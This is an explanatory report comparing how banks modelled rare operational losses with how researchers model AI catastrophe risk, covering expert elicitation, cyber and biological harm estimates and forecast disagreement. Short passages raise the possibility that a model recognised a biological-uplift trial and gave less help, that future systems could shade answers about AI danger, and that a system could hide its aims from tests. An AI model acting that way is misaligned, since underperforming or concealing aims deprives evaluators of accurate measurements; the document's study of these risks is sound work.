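After four years without a loss, an estimate based only on the bank's own records would put the loss rate at zero. Adding an expert's opinion corrects this, and even the expert who is too optimistic improves the early estimate. By year 15, the bank has enough data that the expert's opinion makes little difference.

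The method works less well for the rare losses that determine capital. The bank's own records contain almost no information about those losses, so the estimate comes mostly from the industry data and the expert's judgment.

Lambrigger and colleagues also assume that experts are unbiased on average, and note that only a regulator might be able to detect a bias, because it sees the whole market. If the expert in their example said 0.1, the estimate after four years would be 0.19, which is further from the true value than the estimate without an expert.

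They also assume that experts form their opinions without looking at the bank's losses, but 90% of the surveyed banks used those losses as an input to their scenarios. A bank that then combined the scenarios with the same losses counted some of its evidence twice.

### Where judgement went wrong

The Basel Committee asked the 42 banks whether they explicitly addressed five known biases in their scenario work. Most did not.

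| Bias | What happens | Banks that addressed it |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | People read too much into a small number of past events | 40% |
| Motivational bias | People shade an estimate because they have an interest in the result | 33% |
| Availability | Recent or personally experienced events seem more likely | 31% |
| Anchoring | People start from a figure they have been shown and adjust it too little | 26% |
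| Partition dependence | People spread probability too evenly over the categories on offer | 26% |

Anchoring is especially harmful here because it makes the range of estimates too narrow and the 99.9th percentile too low. It is also hard to avoid, because supervisors wanted participants to study past losses before a workshop. That is sensible preparation, but it gives everyone a figure to start from.

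Partition dependence means that the way a form divides losses into ranges can change the probabilities people give. Suppose a form offers four ranges of loss, and someone who has no idea how likely each one is gives them 25% each. If the bank splits the top range in two, the same person gives each of the five ranges 20%, and the probability of a loss in the old top range rises to 40%. Expertise reduces this effect, but the Basel Committee cites research that found it even among experts in probability.

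Very small probabilities are also hard to estimate because experts get almost no feedback on them. Basel II told banks to check their scenarios against actual losses over time. But a once-in-a-century event has only about a 10% chance of happening in any ten years, so a decade without one is little evidence that the experts were right. Yet the result depends heavily on the frequency they choose. In the €20 million example, changing it from once in ten years to once in 100 cuts the one-in-a-thousand-year loss from €371 million to €100 million (with "worst" meaning one event in 10).

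Banks could check many scenarios together. A bank with 100 independent scenarios, each expected once in a century, should see about one of them a year. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision did something similar and found that scenarios and internal records implied broadly consistent frequencies of large losses. This is the best evidence that the experts' numbers were reasonable, though they must have matched the records partly because the experts had seen them. The comparison also provides little evidence about losses far larger than any the banks had recorded.

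A real exercise at the French banking group BPCE gave less reassuring results. Guégan and Hassani (2011), in *A mathematical resurgence of risk management*, used estimates from the group's almost 250 risk managers. Because the managers differed in experience and information, the researchers asked them only for the largest loss each type of event could cause in a given period, then fitted an extreme value distribution to the answers.

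For internal fraud in retail banking, the managers' answers implied capital of €7.2 million, while the group's recorded losses implied €190 million. Guégan and Hassani suggest the gap may indicate that the controls meant to prevent such frauds failed, but they acknowledge that the comparison is open to challenge because the two methods differ in theory. For internal fraud in payment and settlement, the managers' answers implied capital of more than a billion billion euros, over ten thousand times the world's annual economic output. The fitted tail parameter was 4.3. The researchers rejected the result, which they blamed on mixing different kinds of incident in one category.

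The two methods ranked the categories in broadly the same order, so BPCE's managers seem to have known which risks were larger, even where their figures were no use for setting capital.

### Why supervisors distrusted low numbers

Capital is expensive, so a bank gained if its experts gave low estimates. The people who understood a business best were often the managers who ran it, and they could make it look safer by describing a smaller disaster. A supervisor would find it hard to prove them wrong.

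US supervisors responded by suggesting that banks model their scenarios separately. *Interagency Guidance on The Advanced Measurement Approaches for Operational Risk* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and three other bank regulators (the FDIC, OCC and OTS), warned that imagined and observed losses were difficult to combine credibly. The agencies suggested that a bank compare the scenario model's result with the range of statistical uncertainty around its main estimate. If the result fell inside that range, the bank could use it as its estimate. Otherwise, the bank had to investigate both models.

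This gave scenarios considerable influence, because the range could be very wide. With 100 recorded losses, the example bank's range ran from about €174 million to €2.3 billion. A scenario figure anywhere in that range would be statistically compatible with the records, although the agencies said they would examine figures near either end more closely.

The agencies were much stricter about using judgement to adjust a finished estimate. They accepted that a credible process could in principle move the estimate up or down, but would allow a reduction "only in extremely limited circumstances". Ames and colleagues report that banks widely believed US regulators would let scenarios raise capital but never lower it.

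European supervisors were more willing to accept expert judgement, according to Ames and colleagues. In the 2009 survey, scenarios contributed a median of 64% of capital at European banks and 33% at North American banks. A shortage of data can't explain much of this gap, because the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision judged that the two groups had reasonably comparable amounts of internal loss data.

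Ames and colleagues complain that the American approach gave banks little reward for improving their controls. Suppose the example bank, with ten losses a year and a one-in-a-thousand-year loss of €631 million, installs a system that halves the number of losses. The true one-in-a-thousand-year loss falls immediately to €388 million. But if the model uses the average of the past ten years, the measured frequency falls only to 9.5 in the first year, and the capital figure only to €609 million. If the system prevents only very rare losses, the benefit may never appear in the records. Scenarios could reflect the improvement immediately, but only if supervisors let banks use them to lower the capital figure.

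Supervisors replied that a forecast of fewer losses is easy to make and takes years to disprove. If they had accepted such forecasts freely, a bank with poor controls and persuasive managers could have reduced its capital as easily as a bank that had really improved. Ames and colleagues call this caution "not unreasonable", but still want supervisors to review scenarios thoroughly and allow reductions where the evidence supports them. Two of the three worked for the consultancy Oliver Wyman and the third advised State Street, a large American bank. They therefore had an interest in the outcome, but the problem they describe is real.

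Allowing only increases guards against managers who understate the disasters they report, but it also gives them a reason to report fewer. A manager who reports a new way to lose €500 million may raise the bank's capital requirement.

### What the workshops were good for

To estimate the cost of a disaster, experts have to work out how it would happen, and they may notice a missing check along the way. In a workshop on rogue trading, for example, they might discover that the same employee can both enter and confirm a trade. The bank should fix this whether it would lead to a loss once in 20 years or once in 200. Ames and colleagues found that these discussions often produced new ideas for controlling risk, much as a large loss does.

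Banks valued the process of calculating capital more than the capital figures it produced. ORX (2016), the loss-data association, surveyed 53 banks in January 2016, when the Basel Committee was about to propose replacing the banks' internal models. 87% said internal methods of calculating capital helped them manage operational risk better, and they most often credited inputs such as scenario analysis and loss data. Only 32% thought the final capital figures led to better risk management. ORX's members had an interest in defending their models, which makes their low opinion of the models' output more convincing.

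But the workshops might have worked less well with no capital figure attached. More than half of the banks thought senior managers would pay less attention to operational risk if internal methods no longer determined the capital requirement.

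## How is the risk of AI catastrophe modelled?

Researchers who model AI catastrophe usually begin with a scenario for how the harm would happen, as the banks' workshops did. They split the scenario into steps, ask experts how likely each step is to succeed with and without AI, and multiply the probabilities. This method has produced dollar figures for cybercrime. Researchers who tried it on biological attacks decided that there was too little evidence to support a number, and researchers have not agreed on a list of steps for loss of control.

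The approach comes from nuclear power. As Jackson and colleagues recount, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the first large study of this kind in 1975, estimating the chance of a reactor accident from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to happen first. Engineers can use a diagram called a fault tree to work backwards from an accident to its possible causes, or an event tree to work forwards from a first failure to its possible consequences.

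Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that AI risk modelling needs both a causal account of how harm could occur and numerical estimates. The account can be compared with a risk tolerance only if it includes numbers, and estimates made without it tend to cover whatever is easiest to measure. In their view, most published estimates stop at a model's score on a capability test.

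### From a test score to a loss

The most developed version of the method comes from SaferAI, the non-profit that scored the developers' frameworks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe it in general terms. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack. It has six steps:

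1. Choose the scenarios. Each one combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a type of attack. The researchers' categories allow 560 combinations, and they kept nine, favouring attacks that were already common and that AI seemed likely to help with.
2. Break each scenario into four numbers: how many groups attack, how often each group tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does. The chance of success is the product of the chances of getting through each necessary stage of the attack.
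3. Estimate these numbers for a world without useful AI, from crime statistics and past cases, and have an expert review them. As a check, the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, who objected to all three.
4. Choose tests of AI ability that bear on the numbers. The cyber study used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws, and ranked the tasks by difficulty.
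5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers by simulation. In each run, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every number from that expert's range, and multiplies.

The invented figures below show the arithmetic for one scenario.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups attacking | 100 | 120 |
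| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected harm per year | $10 million | $36 million |

Because the four numbers are multiplied together, the expected harm rises 3.6-fold even though none of them rises by more than 60%. A developer that looked only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss more than half of the increase. Errors multiply too, so if the experts put each number 50% too high, the estimate of expected harm will be about five times too high.

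The result depends mostly on the fifth step, because no data connect test scores to crime rates. The researchers ask experts to imagine an AI that solves a certain task more than 90% of the time and mostly fails at anything harder, then to estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to it would be to get through a given stage. In an earlier pilot, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), cybersecurity experts estimated that an AI able to solve all of Cybench would raise the probability of success to between 40% and 65%, a wide range for one number in one scenario.

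### The expert panel

For the cyber study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The panel worked on one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small companies. Each expert made up to 50 estimates per round, covering ten numbers at five levels of AI ability, and the panel held a discussion between the two rounds. Each estimate included a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lay between those two. Letting experts set their own confidence level is meant to reduce overconfidence.

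The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100% while a number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, and another gave the same answer at every level of AI capability.

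The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from everyone else's. An expert who knows that others disagree has a reason to give a wide range. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between individual experts, so some took account of the disagreement and others hardly did.

The nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, more than nine experts could supply, so Murray and colleagues also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, where they could compare the two groups, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When the estimates were multiplied together, the human panel's figure for the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated one.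 The human results were also very skewed. Their average lay above the middle half of the simulation runs because a minority of very high estimates determined it, much as a few huge losses determined a bank's capital.

For seven of the nine scenarios, the models showed more risk with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, and much more still with an AI that could solve every task in both tests. None of the four numbers explained most of the increase across scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, and offer them mainly so that other experts can see where they disagree. This is sensible, because an expert who thinks the total is wrong can dispute the number of attackers or the damage per attack, which a verdict of "low" doesn't allow.

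Cybench was meant to be hard enough to leave the best models room to improve, but their scores have risen quickly. GPT-4o solved 12.5% of its tasks in May 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in the autumn of 2025. By July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues, the best score was about 93%, and they rejected the test because its scores no longer separated strong models. The case that Murray and colleagues had treated as a future possibility occurred in well under a year. A harder test requires a new ranking of tasks and a new round of expert estimates.

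### The average year and the worst year

A bank's simulation produced a million imaginary years, some quiet and some disastrous. The SaferAI simulation instead produces many estimates of the harm in an average year. The spread of its results therefore reflects how unsure the experts are about expected harm, not how much harm can vary from year to year.

The example bank loses €33 million in an average year and €631 million in a one-in-a-thousand year. If a panel of experts knew everything about that bank's losses, the SaferAI method would give a single figure of €33 million with no spread, and would leave out the €631 million.

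Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk where losses have a fat tail, and recommend modelling the tail separately. They also fit the experts' answers with curves that have a fixed maximum. This prevents absurd results like BPCE's billion billion euros, but rules out anything worse than that maximum. A regulator could use such a model to enforce a limit on expected harm, but would need the separate tail model to enforce a limit on the probability of a billion-dollar incident.

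### Putting a price on AI-assisted cybercrime

Anterola and colleagues made the boldest attempt so far to turn this kind of model into a limit that a developer could apply. For each type of cyberattack, they calculate

expected harm = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and h is the average harm from a success. They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines British and American crime surveys with figures for security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but most victims don't report.

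They divide the $500 billion among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to attacks on infrastructure. One type is ransomware against large organisations, with 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which makes $100 billion. They then add the effect of giving the public access to an AI as capable as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. They assume that it adds 10% more attempts, of which 60% succeed:

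5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

The addition across all ten types is $67.9 billion a year. To bring that below the $1 billion figure in SB 53, the developer would have to cut criminals' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them. The same calculation gives about 7% with the low estimate of cybercrime and 0.7% with the high one.

The table shows their estimates of added harm per year under different kinds of release.

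| Who can use the model | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| The public, through the developer's service | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
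| The developer's own staff | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The structure is useful because it makes the risk depend on who can reach the model as well as what it can do. The numbers are much weaker. Anterola and colleagues chose most of them themselves, including the share of criminals that vetting would keep out, and call them illustrative. They also adjusted the ten types of attack to add up to $500 billion. As a result, their scenario without AI has about seven successful attacks a year that each cost at least $3 billion, which looks like far too many.

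The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in six of ten attempts. An earlier round of the same test had three successes in ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues also calculated the rate by multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage, mostly taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%. They report this sevenfold gap but don't resolve it. Using 8.4% instead of 60% reduces the $12 billion in the example to $1.7 billion.

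Other assumptions lower or raise the total. The calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts. If AI also raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts to 60%, the added harm from this type of attack would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The calculation also ignores any help that AI gives to defenders. Anterola and colleagues show that if better defences cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from common fraud and malware, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

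They are confident only that public access exceeds $1 billion, since it does so across the whole range of estimates. But cybercrime already costs $500 billion, so any increase above 0.2% would exceed $1 billion. About 73% of the added harm comes from cheap, common attacks, and their calculation gives $49.9 billion even for a model that never completes the simulated attack. If weak and strong models both exceed the limit by about 50 times or more, it doesn't help a developer decide which is too dangerous to release.

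Anterola and colleagues point out that the comparison also mixes two kinds of harm. Their figures are totals for a year of mostly small crimes, while SB 53 concerns harm from a single incident. A rough calculation from their inputs puts the chance of AI causing an extra billion-dollar incident at about one in 380 a year. Only two of the ten types of attack cause more than $1 billion in harm on average, and AI adds about 0.0026 successful attacks of those types a year.

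Even this depends on how much harm varies around the average. A successful attack through a supplier's software causes $500 million of harm on average, and the calculation adds 0.35 of these attacks a year. If one in ten of them cost more than twice the average, the chance of an extra billion-dollar incident would rise to about one in 27. An equation that uses only average harm can't distinguish between these cases, even though a developer with a tolerance of 1% a year would pass in one and fail in the other.

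### Biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues applied the same equation to biological attacks, measuring harm in deaths instead of dollars, but stopped before calculating an estimate. For cybercrime, a modeller can look up how many attacks happen and what they cost. For sophisticated biological attacks, there have been almost no past attempts, nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there are no outcomes to check their estimates against.

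Test scores are also harder to interpret because an attack has several stages. Some mainly require information, which language models can provide, and others require materials and practical skill. Suppose an attack has three stages with success rates of 50%, 5% and 4%, so that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. An AI that made the first stage certain to succeed would raise this only to one in 500. On this reasoning, a model can get top marks on tests of biological knowledge and still add little risk.

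Anterola and colleagues warn against relying on low success rates for long. If an attacker has several ways past a difficult stage, the chance that at least one works is higher than the chance for any single one. They also cite evidence that automation and specialised design software are weakening the practical barriers, so success rates may rise.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from Anthropic's trials of how much its models help people to plan such work. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without AI help, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the factor of two that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. Graders then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The samples were small and the results came without confidence intervals, so all these differences may be noise. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised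 the trial and given less help. Anterola and colleagues conclude that no existing test of biological risk is at once hard enough for current models, accepted across companies and broad enough to cover a whole attack.

### Networks of causes

Multiplying the probabilities of success at each stage of an attack gives the right answer only if each probability is conditional on success at the earlier stages. Suppose there is a 30% chance that attackers have a very capable AI, and that they get through each of two stages 80% of the time with it and 20% of the time without it. On average, each stage has a 38% chance of success, and 38% of 38% is about 14%. The true chance of getting through both stages is 22%, because the same AI helps at both.

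An expert who knows that the attackers have passed the first stage should put their chance of passing the second at 58%, because passing the first makes it more likely that they have the capable AI. Multiplying this by the 38% chance of passing the first stage gives a 22% chance of passing both. Murray and colleagues ask their experts for this kind of conditional estimate, but few people can work one out in their heads.

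A Bayesian network can model the risk of AI catastrophe. The modeller draws each variable as a point and adds arrows from causes to effects. A table at each point gives the probability of each outcome for every combination of its causes. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result or a report of an attack, a computer updates the other probabilities.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose using these networks to judge whether an AI system has crossed a risk threshold. In a case study of phishing, they break the effect of AI into measurable variables, such as the volume of messages and the strength of countermeasures, and show how to recombine them. They deliberately do not propose a definitive threshold.

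SaferAI's models are also Bayesian networks, but they are simpler and mostly follow a single attack from start to finish. For example, they leave out any link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more attackers. The network in the Berkeley proposal covers more of the surrounding causes, including the defenders.

This makes the network more realistic but much harder to fill in. A yes-or-no variable with three yes-or-no causes needs eight probabilities, and one with ten causes needs 1,024. Someone has to supply them, usually from little data. The arrows also can't form a loop, so a standard network can't show defenders reacting to attackers who then change their methods. Banks faced a similar trade-off with copulas, which could model the links between losses only if someone could estimate how strong those links were.

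Rodriguez and colleagues estimate costs instead of many of these probabilities. According to Murray and colleagues, the method identifies the stages that use at least 10% of an attack's resources and measures how much cheaper AI makes them. Cost is easier to observe than the chance of success, but a developer would still have to estimate how many more attacks a given fall in cost would cause.

### Inventing disasters and pricing them

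All these models can cover only disasters that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. They want to imagine as many of the last group as possible before those catastrophes happen.

Under the proposal, an agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe and sends it to insurance underwriters, who decide what an insurer should charge for a risk. The underwriters estimate how likely the event is and how much it would cost, taking account of any real incidents. The agency combines their answers with its earlier estimates, publishes the result along with the story, and starts another. The writers and the underwriters work separately so that the people who invent a disaster do not also estimate how likely it is.

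American terrorism insurance provides a precedent. A federal programme sends insurers a description of an imaginary attack, including its place and hour, and asks how much it would cost them. The insurers estimate only the losses, which they can do by adding up the value of the buildings they cover in the affected area, without judging whether the attack will happen. The AI version also requires estimating a probability, which banks' experts already struggled to do.

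An underwriter needs a detailed story to estimate the cost of an event, but each added detail makes that exact story less likely, even as it makes it more convincing. For example, an attack on one city on one morning is far less likely than a similar attack somewhere that year. To estimate the total risk, the agency would have to decide how many similar events each story represents, and avoid counting the same event twice when stories overlap.

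Carpenter and colleagues add up the losses with the same mathematics as the banks, and assume that the average loss is finite. For some types of bank loss, the fitted curves implied an infinite average, and there is less reason to trust the assumption for disasters that could affect whole countries. The procedure could still be useful without a reliable total if the stories reveal weak controls, as the banks' workshops did.

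### Can anyone check the results?

Jackson and colleagues based their account of the field's open problems on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Validation was among the least developed areas. Modellers can check a flood risk model against decades of flood records, but they have no comparable records for AI catastrophes, and the models are meant to estimate the risk before one happens.

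The experts suggested checking the parts of a model instead. A controlled trial can measure how much an AI helps novices with one stage of an attack, and modellers can compare the result with the figure in the model. They can also vary each input to see which ones change the model's output. A model that passes these checks is consistent, but it can still be wrong about how often catastrophes happen. The figures for a world without AI will become harder to update, because criminals increasingly use AI in ways that incident reports don't record.

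Another concern was that most current models ignore dependence between their inputs. Five inputs have ten possible pairwise links, and ten inputs have 45. Estimating every link may add more uncertainty than it removes, which is a good argument for keeping the models small.

Workshop participants also discussed using AI models in place of human experts, as SaferAI did. The models are cheap and available, but asking an AI how dangerous AI is seems somewhat circular, especially if future systems can recognise the question and have a reason to give a certain answer.

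The most important finding for setting a threshold is that many of these models probably give only a lower bound on the total risk, because they cover a few scenarios out of a very large number. A system fails if the lower bound is above the limit, but a developer learns very little from a lower bound below the limit, which is when they would want to release the system.

The experts therefore expected the field to use several models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage but both show that one safeguard prevents more harm than another. A developer could act on that result without knowing the total. The method of Wisakanto and colleagues, which Jackson and colleagues also review, is less precise. It places each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, much as the British government does in its register of national risks.

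### Loss of control

Modellers of cyberattacks share a common list of attack stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes or resists human direction, has no past cases from which to write such a catalogue, and Jackson and colleagues note that no equivalent exists.

Modellers also can't use a world without AI as a baseline for the risk that AI systems escape control, because that risk wouldn't exist there. They therefore count the whole risk as added risk, and they have no historical rate from which to start the estimate.

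Without an agreed list of stages, the modeller's choice of stages can determine the estimate. If a modeller divides loss of control into five stages and gives each a 50% chance, the total is about 3%, but dividing the same event into ten stages at 50% each gives about 0.1%. Each of the ten stages should get a higher probability because it covers a smaller part of the event, but people may not adjust enough. Murray and colleagues make the related point that a model specifying particular routes will miss others that an expert might have allowed for in a single overall estimate.

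The stages are also likely to share a cause, because a system that can hide its aims from one test can probably hide them from the next.

Touzet and colleagues would not rely on probabilities alone for outcomes this severe. They found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations all combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever the estimate. AI developers find it hard to guarantee that a model meets such requirements, because they train it on data instead of designing each part, and so have no design from which to prove how it will behave. Touzet and colleagues want more research into systems that could be proven safe. For now, most probability estimates for loss of control are direct forecasts of the whole event.

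## How much do the estimates differ between modellers?

Modellers who estimate the same rare disaster often disagree by a factor of ten or more. When researchers fitted several curves to the same banks' losses, the capital figures differed by much more than that. Forecasts of a global AI catastrophe by 2050 differ by a factor of five even among four AI models that answered the same question. If a risk limit lies inside such a range, whether a developer passes depends on which modeller makes the estimate.

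### What the banks' ranges compared

Two banks can report different capital figures because one is riskier, because they have recorded different losses, or because they use different models. To measure the effect of the model, a researcher has to give every modeller the same data or portfolio.

Ames and colleagues cite two wide ranges for operational risk capital. One, roughly tenfold, comes from a 2005 chapter by Andrew Kuritzkes and Hal Scott, who is also one of Ames's co-authors. The other, up to twentyfold, comes from Kuritzkes's published comment on the study of six banks by de Fontnouvelle and colleagues. Ames and colleagues don't explain what the tenfold range compared, so it is weak evidence of how much models differ.

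The twenty-to-one range comes from differences in banks' losses rather than differences between models. Kuritzkes changed only the tail parameter for the hypothetical bank, using values that de Fontnouvelle and colleagues had estimated for six banks by one method. Four of the six values gave capital of $625 million or less, and the other two gave more than $3 billion.

Kuritzkes asked whether such gaps were real or "artifacts of measurement". Chance could explain much of the spread. If all six banks had a true tail parameter of 0.68, estimates from 30 to 200 large losses would have standard errors of about 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a standard deviation of about 0.15 across the six actual estimates. The banks probably did differ, but one year of losses isn't enough to tell by how much.

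Market risk gives a cleaner comparison, because supervisors could ask banks to model identical portfolios. Fifteen banks did so for the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013). Ames and colleagues found that the highest result was two to three times the lowest, depending on the portfolio. On a diversified portfolio, about a quarter of the variation came from multipliers that supervisors applied to the banks' results, rather than from disagreement between modellers.

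Seventeen banks took part in a second exercise, the Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), which included more complex portfolios. For the two most diversified portfolios, the standard deviation of the capital requirement was 24% to 30% of the average. The Committee then recalculated one of the risk measures using the same length of data, treatment of time periods and percentile method for every bank. The variation fell by only about a third. The rest came from differences in the banks' calculations of what the portfolios would have gained or lost in the past.

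Market risk has the best data and the most settled methods of any bank risk, so a two- to threefold range is probably close to the best that modellers of operational risk or AI risk could hope for.

The capital that banks reported varied less between regions than the twenty-to-one range suggests. In the Basel Committee's *Results from the 2008 Loss Data Collection Exercise for Operational Risk* (2009), median capital for banks with internal models ranged from 7.8% of gross income in Australia to 12.4% in Japan. But the typical Japanese bank held €87 million of capital for each loss above €100,000 that it suffered in a year, while the typical European bank held €12.5 million. Capital seems to have followed income more closely than losses. One possible reason is that banks and supervisors already had a plausible total in mind. The figures can't show whether this is right, because they reflect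 differences in real risk and data as well as in models.

### Different models, the same losses

In *A Tale of Tails*, Dutta and Perry (2006) of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston isolated the effect of model choice on operational risk estimates. Using losses that American regulators had collected in 2004, they chose seven institutions, each with at least 1,000 losses of $10,000 or more. They calculated the 99.9th percentile for each institution with several severity models. Because the losses stayed the same, any difference between two capital figures for one institution came from the model.

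The simplest method, empirical sampling, uses no curve. The computer draws future losses at random from the recorded ones, so no simulated loss can be larger than the largest on record. Dutta and Perry also fitted standard curves such as the lognormal to all the losses, and used extreme value theory to fit the largest 5% or 10% separately. Their own preference was the g-and-h distribution, which stretches a bell curve:

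X = A + B × ((e^(gZ) − 1)/g) × e^(hZ²/2)

Here Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, A and B set the location and scale of the losses, g makes the curve lopsided, and h makes its tail heavier.

For whole institutions, the median capital figure was 0.27% of assets with empirical sampling and 0.79% with the g-and-h distribution, a nearly threefold difference. Dutta and Perry considered these the only two methods that gave realistic figures at all seven institutions. With extreme value theory applied to the largest 5% of losses, the capital figure exceeded total assets at three of the seven institutions.

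Rejecting models that fit the data badly eliminated the thin-tailed curves, which failed at almost every institution, but the models that passed still gave very different estimates. Many passed the tests because they matched the ordinary losses well, even though they matched the largest ones poorly.

*An Appendix to A Tale of Tails*, by Dutta and Perry, gives results for retail banking alone. The table converts its medians into dollars for a bank with $100 billion of assets.

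| Model | Institutions modelled | Institutions where it fitted | Median capital for retail banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical sampling | 6 | 6 | $50 million |
| g-and-h | 6 | 6 | $110 million |
| Lognormal | 6 | 5 | $360 million |
| Generalised Pareto, all losses | 6 | 3 | $630 million |
| Extreme value theory, largest 10% | 4 | 4 | $670 million |
| Loglogistic | 6 | 4 | $790 million |
| Extreme value theory, largest 5% | 4 | 4 | $13.8 billion |

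The highest figure is about 275 times the lowest. Without the last row, the highest is still 16 times the lowest. The two extreme value results differ only in how many losses count as large, yet one is about 20 times the other. Tests of fit were little help in choosing that cut-off, because for whole institutions almost every cut-off Dutta and Perry tried passed. Cameron's *Ridiculous, flawed, too diverse* reports critics' complaint that different models can turn one dataset into capital figures billions of dollars apart.

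The effect of the severity curve also depends on the frequency model. In de Fontnouvelle and colleagues' main simulation, the Pareto estimate was nearly seven times the lognormal one, but with two other frequency models it was only three times or one and a half times as high. A supervisor who fixed only the severity curve would therefore remove only some of the variation.

Dutta and Perry concluded that the problems came more often from the models than from the data, and suggested the g-and-h distribution as a benchmark. It gave the most stable results, but they judged its fit from graphs instead of formal tests. They also counted a capital estimate as reasonable only if it was below 3% of assets, about eight times the median that banks had reported, so their plausibility test was partly circular. Using an earlier set of losses, Moscadelli had preferred extreme value theory, which did worst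 in Dutta and Perry's comparison.

### A range in capital is a wider range in probability

Modellers who disagree about how much capital a bank needs disagree even more about the probability of a loss of a given size, and an AI developer needs that kind of probability.

Suppose two modellers use Pareto curves with a tail parameter of 0.7, but at each small probability, one estimates a loss ten times larger than the other does. Their capital figures differ tenfold, but their probabilities for any given large loss differ about 27-fold.

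The effect is stronger when the tail parameters differ. Under Kuritzkes's assumptions, the hypothetical bank's annual chance of a single loss above $1 billion is about one in 23,000 with the lowest tail parameter and one in 180 with the highest. This is a nearly 130-fold range in probability, compared with a twentyfold range in capital.

### Direct forecasts of AI catastrophe

Most estimates of the worst AI outcomes are direct forecasts of the whole event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (September 2026) introduced a dashboard of such forecasts. The forecasts come from four AI models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. The institute defines a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population, and publishes the median of the four answers.

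On September 10, the median probability of a catastrophe with AI as its proximate cause was 0.01% within 12 months and 0.47% by the end of 2030. In May and June, the institute had asked its panel of human experts a similar question, and they gave 0.3% by 2030. Both groups also forecast the chance of a global catastrophe from any cause.

| Forecast | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, human experts | 2% | 5% |
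| AI catastrophe, AI models | 6% | 12.3% |
| Any catastrophe, human experts | 4.2% | 10% |
| Any catastrophe, AI models | 8.5% | 19% |

Subtracting the AI figures from the totals leaves about 2.2% for all other causes by 2050 in the experts' estimates and 2.5% in the AI models'. The subtraction is rough because these are medians, but the two sets of estimates seem fairly close on pandemics, wars and other dangers, and seem to differ mainly on AI.

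The four AI models' forecasts for 2050 also differed, from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra, a range that includes the experts' 2%. The forecasts depended less on the pace of AI progress over the next six months than on the choice of model. Assuming faster progress, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast of progress, raised the forecast for 2030 by a factor of only 1.42. Agreement between the four models would be weak evidence in any case, since they come from two companies and were probably trained on much of the same text.

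The institute's earlier tournament, in 2022, found a similar split between AI experts and superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting contests. The experts' median was a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the superforecasters' median was about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% and 0.38%. Months of discussion did little to bring the groups' estimates closer.

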